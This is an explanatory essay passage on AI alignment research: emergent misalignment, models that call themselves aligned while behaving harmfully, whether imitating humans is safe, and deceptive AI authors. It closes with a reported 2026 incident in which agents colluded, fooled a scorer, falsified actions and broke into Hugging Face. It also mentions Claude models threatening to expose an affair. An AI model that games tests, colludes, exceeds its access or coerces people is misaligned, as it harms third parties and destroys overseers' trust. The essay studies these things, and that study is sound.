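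How far misalignment spreads also depends on the kind of request. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on bad replies in one of the twelve combinations and tested it on all of them. Misalignment spread readily to other subjects, but less to other tasks. Advice and tutoring affected each other strongly, perhaps because replies in both can tell the user what to do.

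The simplest version of the persona account would not predict this, because a malicious character should be malicious in any job. Some tasks, such as summarizing a passage about mathematics, offer few opportunities for harm, and Askin and colleagues confirmed that prompts with more room for a harmful but coherent reply produced more such replies. But differences in opportunity can't be the whole explanation, because training on critiques and training on tutoring had different effects on the same tutoring prompts.

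They also reproduced the pattern in an artificial language with no characters to imitate. Each task had two permitted answers, such as the first or the last item in a sequence. A small network first learned both, then learned to always give one, and finally learned to give the other for a single combination of subject and task. The change spread to other combinations, again further across subjects than across tasks. So a network can generalise broadly from a narrow lesson even when it has no character to play. Breadth alone is therefore weak evidence for the persona account of ordinary models, though this result doesn't refute that account.

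Subliminal learning is a harder case for the rule about characters. Askin and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model fine-tuned on number sequences from an owl-loving model came to prefer owls. Numbers from a misaligned model passed on its misalignment in the same way, even after the numbers were filtered to remove any trace of it. Asking what sort of character would write those numbers gives no useful answer, at least for a human reader.

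### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

A persona is supposed to be consistent, so a model that has adopted a malicious one should also describe itself as malicious, unless the persona is deceptive. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct separately on each of six harmful datasets. They then gave each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system, and asked 150 times which one it resembled more. They also counted how many of 350 questions each model answered harmfully at least once in ten attempts.

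| Harmful training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The models in the first row behaved like open villains. When asked to pick their own answer from a pair, they recognised their harmful answers 88 to 99% of the time but did no better than chance on their harmless ones. The model trained on insecure code instead claimed 97% of its harmless answers and only 14% of its most harmful ones. Weckauff and colleagues call the first pattern a coherent persona and the second an inverted persona.

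The persona selection model can explain why a model admits to being a villain or why it denies it, since villains can be frank or deceitful. Someone who hides flaws in code is deceitful by definition, so it makes sense that the model trained on insecure code denied it. But the model trained on bad medical advice admitted it, even though that advice was also presented as good. Without a way to predict which training data will produce which kind of villain, the theory only describes the outcome after the fact.

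Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training may raise the traits behind harmful behaviour without raising those behind self-description. Their preliminary analysis supports this, since the directions for the two sets of traits were nearly at right angles in every model. The split between datasets might instead reflect how researchers wrote the examples rather than their subject matter, because the three datasets that produced coherent personas all come from the same earlier study and the other three come from elsewhere. Either way, a developer can't rely on asking a fine-tuned model whether it is aligned.

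### Persona-model collapse

All these versions of the persona account assume that fine-tuning leaves the model's ability to play characters intact and changes only which character it plays. Costa and Vicente argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) that this ability deteriorates. They had four large models answer a questionnaire about moral values in the role of 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. In each role, the models answered 30 questions ten times on a scale from 0 to 5.

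After training on insecure code, the tour guide's answers moved to the ends of the scale, which suggests that the training did more than turn the assistant into a villain. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before the training and in 73% after it. Its answers also became less stable when the same persona faced the same question again. A measure of this stability fell by 75% on average across the four models.

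The models could still answer general-knowledge questions about as well as before, and GPT-4o followed simple formatting instructions perfectly, so they had not broken down. But fine-tuning on secure code did much of the same damage, raising GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48% and cutting average stability by 60%. Most of the loss of stability therefore comes from this kind of fine-tuning in general, and harmful content adds to it.

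Costa and Vicente also measured the activity inside one of the models, Qwen3-235B, as it read descriptions of 1,000 people. They estimated how many directions account for most of the variation in activity from one description to another. Training on insecure code lowered this number by 10.5% in the final layer, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all the layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. A shift of every persona in the same dark direction would not change the number, so something else must have happened too, but the effect is small.

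Collapse explains the extreme and erratic answers, which selection alone does not. But it doesn't explain why a model trained on archaic bird names should place itself in the 19th century, or why a model trained to write insecure code should stay safe when the training prompts ask for insecure code. A model that had only lost a stable persona would give confused answers, not ones that fit a particular time or motive. Costa and Vicente accept that both processes could happen in the same fine-tuning run.

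Costa and Vicente also compared the misaligned models with the original models playing openly toxic characters. The toxic characters rated care and fairness low, but most of the misaligned models, answering as themselves, rated nearly all moral values highly. Costa and Vicente take this as evidence that the misaligned models had not simply switched to a toxic persona. The models could also be playing a deceitful persona that gives respectable answers, which would fit the inverted persona that Weckauff and colleagues found in a model trained on insecure code.

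As a next experiment, they propose fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers when it plays the tour guide and the other characters. This could separate the two processes. If the assistant still became broadly harmful, a change in which persona the model plays would be enough to cause emergent misalignment. If the assistant stayed harmless, the damage to the other characters would look like part of the cause.

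## Whether imitating humans makes a model as safe as a human

A developer who can't fully control which persona a model adopts might still hope that imitation limits the damage. The argument goes as follows:

- In any situation, a perfect imitator does only what some human would do there, and does it about as often as humans would.
- Very few humans would cause a catastrophe, whatever their situation.
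- So a perfect imitator would very rarely cause one.

A model that imitates humans could still be as safe as a human even though its training text includes swindlers and bullies. The model would imitate them too, but it would swindle and bully only as often as humans do, and society already copes with that.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a model trained to imitate humans probably wouldn't cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and hardly anyone who did would let it die out. A learner that took control and let humanity die out would be easy to tell apart from a human, so it would be a very poor imitator. Imitation training pushes a learner towards being indistinguishable from humans, so they think anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to justify every step leading to it. They don't extend the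 argument to reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, because those are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible.

A low training loss only weakly supports the argument. Suppose a model matches the human distribution except in a fraction ε of its replies, where it does something no human would do. This raises its loss by −log₂(1 − ε), or about 1.44ε bits per reply. The increase is about 0.0014 bits if one reply in a thousand is like this, and about a millionth of a bit if one in a million is, differences too small for any realistic measurement of the loss to reveal.

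### Predicting people and thinking like them

The AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) objects to calling these models imitators. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he argues that predicting a person is harder than being one. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what follows. Similarly, someone who makes up nonsense words can write anything, while a predictor has to work out which nonsense that person will choose. He adds that an actress who can predict all of a person's mistakes isn't as error-prone as that person. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task rewards ability beyond the human level, and that it would be surprising if a network trained on it thought the way humans do.

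One reviewer of the post objected that its title makes a claim about the trained model, while the post only establishes what the training task is. For safety, it matters more that the argument from imitation is about what the model does, not how it thinks. An actress far cleverer than you who always does what you would do is as safe as you are. Her extra ability becomes dangerous only if something other than the role determines how she uses it, so a critic has to explain what that could be. Cohen and Hutter restate and answer six such explanations.

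Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that a network that can simulate a person making plans must contain the ability to plan, and that this part of the network might plan to take control. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine only returns a plan. If the imitated person would buy computers by emailing suppliers, the routine returns the text of the emails. That text has no effect unless the network as a whole outputs it, and the network outputs what the person would write.

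Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that the learner will learn a slightly wrong version of human planning. People plan over a limited period and for limited ends, but the learner might infer a planner without those limits. Cohen and Hutter answer that training selects hypotheses by how well they fit the data, not by how closely they resemble a better hypothesis. People never take over the world to make sure they finish a paper, so the data distinguish the two kinds of planner in almost every situation. This answer is convincing if the unlimited planner would behave oddly in ordinary tasks, but less so if it would differ from people only when it had an opportunity that nobody in the training text ever had.

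The network might also contain a planner that imitates well during training so that training doesn't change it, then pursues its own goal afterwards, a possibility based on a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others. Cohen and Hutter argue that the only useful thing such a planner does during training is approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating. That requires no planning, so they think training should replace the planner with something simpler. They admit that this argument is not conclusive and that it depends on the network's design.

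Paul Christiano's objection, which he considers possibly rather than probably correct, is about an ideal predictor that weighs every explanation of its data. One explanation is that intelligent beings in another world are broadcasting the data to gain the predictor's trust, so that they can later insert "mistakes" that serve their interests in our world. Cohen and Hutter respond that these beings would first have to single out our world among all the worlds worth influencing. They argue that an explanation that picks out our world directly, without the beings, is simpler, so the predictor should prefer it.

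None of these exchanges involves an experiment, and most concern learners far more capable than the networks of their time. Cohen and Hutter make a good case that takeover is not the natural result of training a system to imitate humans. But they assume that the data is a record of what humans did, and a language model's training text does not meet that condition.

### When there is no human to imitate

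A novelist who writes a murder scene is only writing, but a model that continues the novel while its output controls a computer may do things that the novelist only imagined.

Cohen and Hutter consider a model that treats its context as the start of a story about a superintelligent AI. They argue that no human author knows how to take over the world, so a human-written story can't contain a plan that works. If you wrote such a story and someone connected your document to the internet, your character still wouldn't take over anything. This is a good argument about takeover, but it doesn't cover harms that a novelist knows how to commit. For example, the Claude models that threatened to expose an affair only had to write a plausible email.

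Asking for something beyond human ability raises a different problem, because the model may then imitate something other than a human. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) view a language model as predicting whatever process produces the text it sees, which need not involve a human. In their example, an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was most likely played by two exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine.

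Suppose AIs write 1% of the documents in a corpus, and one in ten AI documents contains a proof of a certain quality, compared with one in a million human documents. The probability that an AI wrote a document containing such a proof is then 99.9%. If a tenth of the AIs capable of writing the proof are malign, a model asked for it assigns a probability of about 10% to a malign author, even though the request mentions neither AI nor anything harmful.

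Hubinger and colleagues are most worried about requests for a complete solution to AI safety, which a human is very unlikely to produce within a year. The model might therefore assign a higher probability to the possibility that a deceptive AI wrote the document to manipulate its readers. This could happen even if the training text includes nothing written by such an AI, since the model only has to assign some probability to one existing. The model could also be dangerous without being superintelligent, just as we wouldn't trust a human researcher who was trying hard to do what a malign superintelligence would do.

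They had a small piece of evidence that models infer AI authors. One of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, asked to continue an article called "The future of AI", ended it with a statement that an AI had written it. But the model had been through post-training, which may have taught it to call itself an AI. When the question of authorship came at the start of the article instead, the model named someone called Sophia as the author. The concern doesn't depend on this example, because the share of text written by AIs rises as people use them more.

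Their advice is to ask for what humans would produce, preferably in a world without advanced AI. They think text written only by humans, even unusual ones, is probably fairly safe. This preserves the argument from imitation but limits what a model can do for us. When we ask for more than humans could do, the model has no human conduct to copy. Asking for a document from the future doesn't avoid the problem. If dangerous AIs are likely to exist by then, the model may predict what one of them would write, so the method is safe only if the future was going to be safe anyway.

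### How rare harm adds up

The claim that few humans would cause a catastrophe is based on the situations humans have been in. A commenter on the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* shares the concern that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case their imitations wouldn't be either. Nobody has ever taken over the world, but that is at least as much because people couldn't as because they chose not to. An exact imitator couldn't either, but Kang and colleagues found that it is hard to make a model "unknow" what the person it imitates wouldn't know.

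If a model causes serious harm at the same rate per conversation as humans do, it is no worse than the people it replaces for the same amount of work. Suppose that rate is one conversation in a million. Over a billion conversations, the model causes about a thousand cases of harm, and so would 100,000 people who each had 10,000 conversations in a lifetime. The model looks far worse when compared with just one of those people, who has only a 1% chance of ever causing such harm, because it has far more conversations.

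The comparison with humans fails for harms that must not happen even once. A model that has a billion conversations a day will have 3.65 trillion in ten years. To keep the chance of any catastrophe over those ten years below 4%, the rate must be below about one in 100 trillion conversations. Neither testing the model nor observing human behaviour could establish a rate that low.

Copies of a model may also fail together. Suppose a thousand guards each have a one in a thousand chance of letting a thief in tonight. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them let a thief in is one in 10³⁰⁰⁰. If they are copies of one model and the same forged message persuades either all of them or none, the chance is one in a thousand. In both cases the expected number of failures is one. Human conspirators have to recruit people who differ from one another, and some of those people will refuse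 or report them.

Developers also select among a model's outputs, which can make rare harm more common. Suppose software samples n replies and keeps the one that scores highest. The reply it keeps can be harmful only if at least one of the n is harmful, so if each has a probability p of being harmful,

P(harm) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

If a model's replies are harmful one time in a million, and a scoring method picks one of a hundred samples, the chance that it picks a harmful reply is at most one in 10,000. This limit holds for any scoring method, even one that always prefers harmful replies. A method that recognises harmful replies and scores them low would reduce the risk.

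The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, generalises the idea. It ranks the possible outputs of a trusted source by some score, then chooses at random from the top fraction q of the source's distribution. Each output becomes at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the source, so a harm that had probability p now has probability at most p/q. Expected damage of any kind also rises by at most a factor of 1/q, provided that the damage is never negative. Choosing from the top 1% therefore makes a rare harm at most a hundred times as likely, as does keeping the best of a hundred samples.

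The guarantee weakens as q shrinks, and q has to be small to get an exceptional result. If only one human answer in ten million is good enough, q has to be about one in ten million, and the bound then allows a harm with a one-in-a-million chance to become certain. Repeated selection weakens the guarantee too. An agent that takes the best of ten options at each of six steps can make a particular sequence of steps up to a million times as likely.

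Reinforcement learning can select even more strongly. Developers often limit it with a penalty on the KL divergence between the new model and the base model. Making a one-in-a-million event nearly certain adds about 20 bits of divergence to a conversation. If the penalty allows a tenth of a bit per token, it allows 100 bits over a 1,000-token conversation, so the penalty alone would not prevent the event. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a penalty can fail to keep a model safe when the base model is a Bayesian predictor. A predictor that is unsure what a trusted person would do has to give some probability to things the person would never do, and training by reward can then make those things more likely.

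### Choosing whom to imitate

The argument from imitation looks stronger if developers choose whom the model imitates, for example by training it only on people known to be careful. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), by Cohen, Hutter and a colleague, gives a guarantee for a learner that starts from scratch and can query its demonstrator about what to do. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, the theorem limits its probability when the learner acts instead, and the learner soon needs to query much less often. This guarantee covers behavior the demonstrator would never show, which log loss hardly measures.

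This approach assumes that the demonstrator is available to answer and would act well in the situations the learner faces. Developers also build language models differently, training them on web text by all kinds of people before training them on selected examples. A few thousand demonstrations by careful people can make a model more likely to adopt a careful persona, but they don't remove what it has already learned from swindlers.

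Another approach is to condition the model on a trustworthy author. Hubinger and colleagues gave another GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution. When they labeled the document a technical report from ARC, a research group that works on the problem, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. The label changed what the model wrote, but that doesn't mean the solution was the model's best attempt, or that a solution existed.

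Labels work only if they are reliable evidence of where a text came from. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on text marked with its date and web address, and keeping false labels out of the training data. A developer could then ask for text from a particular source, and the model would assign a lower probability to the text being a parody or a forgery. But the approach assumes that the source is trustworthy on the subject and that its authors could produce what is requested. If an ordinary researcher's name appears above a result that no human could have produced, the model may treat the name as false.

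The reply closest to current practice is that developers don't need an average human, because post-training gives the model one stable and well-behaved assistant persona. This avoids much of the problem with fictional characters and unknown authors. It assumes that post-training has selected a good persona rather than one that merely behaved well in the training examples, and that the persona persists in long or unusual conversations. Persona drift and emergent misalignment show that neither is guaranteed. It also assumes that the persona determines what the system does, so that nothing else in the network pursues its own goals.

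### Whether a post-trained model is still an imitator

Marks and colleagues set out several views on that last assumption. On the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulation engine, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. Post-training changes how the engine portrays the assistant and may add simple devices, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but it doesn't give the engine its own goals. If this view is right, a system with a safe persona is safe.

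On the shoggoth view, the network has goals of its own, which may be alien, and it plays the assistant because doing so serves them. The name comes from a tentacled monster in horror fiction, which a popular cartoon shows wearing a friendly mask. Just as an actor playing Hamlet could have him call for higher pay for actors, the network could distort the assistant's behaviour to serve its own goals. It could also drop the persona in a situation unlike those in training. Even a thorough understanding of the assistant wouldn't let us predict when either would happen.

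The router view lies between these two. Post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses which persona speaks. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged could keep changing personas until one held the user's attention, even though no persona had the goal of keeping users engaged.

A router could also deceive without a deceitful persona. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could usually play Alice but switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The switch would mislead the user even though neither character lied. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism would be crude, so developers could guess its effective goal from the training.

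It is reasonable to expect post-training to rely on personas, because the network has already learned to model people with all sorts of goals, and a helpful assistant is not very different from some of them. Adapting that ability should be easier than building a new source of goals, much as evolution adapted the same bones into arms, wings and flippers. But reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour with no humans to imitate. Networks that started from random numbers learned to play superhuman chess and Go without any human games. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training will make goals that don't belong to any persona more likely. Their impression was that the persona account became no less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they didn't measure this.

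In a coin-flip experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually made the user's coin land on the side that led to a task the assistant likes, so the assistant's preferences affected text that the assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. In a related test, the model was given the start of a document with instructions for making anthrax, without any chat formatting, and it always changed the subject.

A pure predictor of human text would do neither of these things, so a strict version of the operating system view is wrong. The looser version can explain both results as leakage, meaning that post-training strengthens the assistant's traits in everything the network writes. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired preferences that match the assistant's. The network may instead have learned to write stories that turn out the way the assistant would like.

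Marks and colleagues don't think these results favour one view much over another. A more informative experiment would look for a preference that the assistant doesn't share. If a model steered coin flips, stories and computer code towards the same outcome, and the assistant showed no preference for that outcome when asked or tested, leakage from the assistant would be a poor explanation for the pattern.

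### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

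OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym. Each task required an agent to break into a program through one particular vulnerability and retrieve a secret string called the flag. In perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks, this was impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some with impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board. Within hours they found a way to calculate the flags without breaking into anything.

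The agents kept going after calculating the flags because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them worked on ways to fool this scorer, and some searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly meant to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer did not in fact read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

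A villain persona doesn't explain this behaviour well. The agents were trying to pass a test, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would be widely useful and were inclined to help their peers. The self-sacrifice also counts against the idea that each agent cared only about its own score, but it is weaker evidence than it might seem because some of the volunteers had little budget left or believed the scorer would reject them anyway.

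Other personas might fit better. The training text includes many people who enjoy beating a system together, and an agent that responds to finding a message board with "OH MY GOD!" sounds like one of them. Post-training could also have produced the behaviour more directly, by rewarding models for passing tests without checking carefully how they passed. A researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so we can't tell from the report whether the drive to satisfy the scorer belonged to a persona, to a router or to the network as a whole.

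The case is clearer evidence that copies of a model can fail together. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% took part. They ran on the same model or closely related ones, had similar tasks and read the same messages, so an argument that persuaded one agent was likely to persuade others. Nobody has put human contractors in the same position, but it would be surprising if 90% of them broke into another company's servers to find out how a test was marked.

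Some of the details may be wrong. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about, so its summaries may have made the agents' motives look better than they were. The agents had also falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scorer.

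Cohen and Hutter could accept all this without giving up their conclusion, since they defend only systems trained to imitate humans. But their defence doesn't cover agents like these, which have had a lot of further training and which work for days towards a goal.
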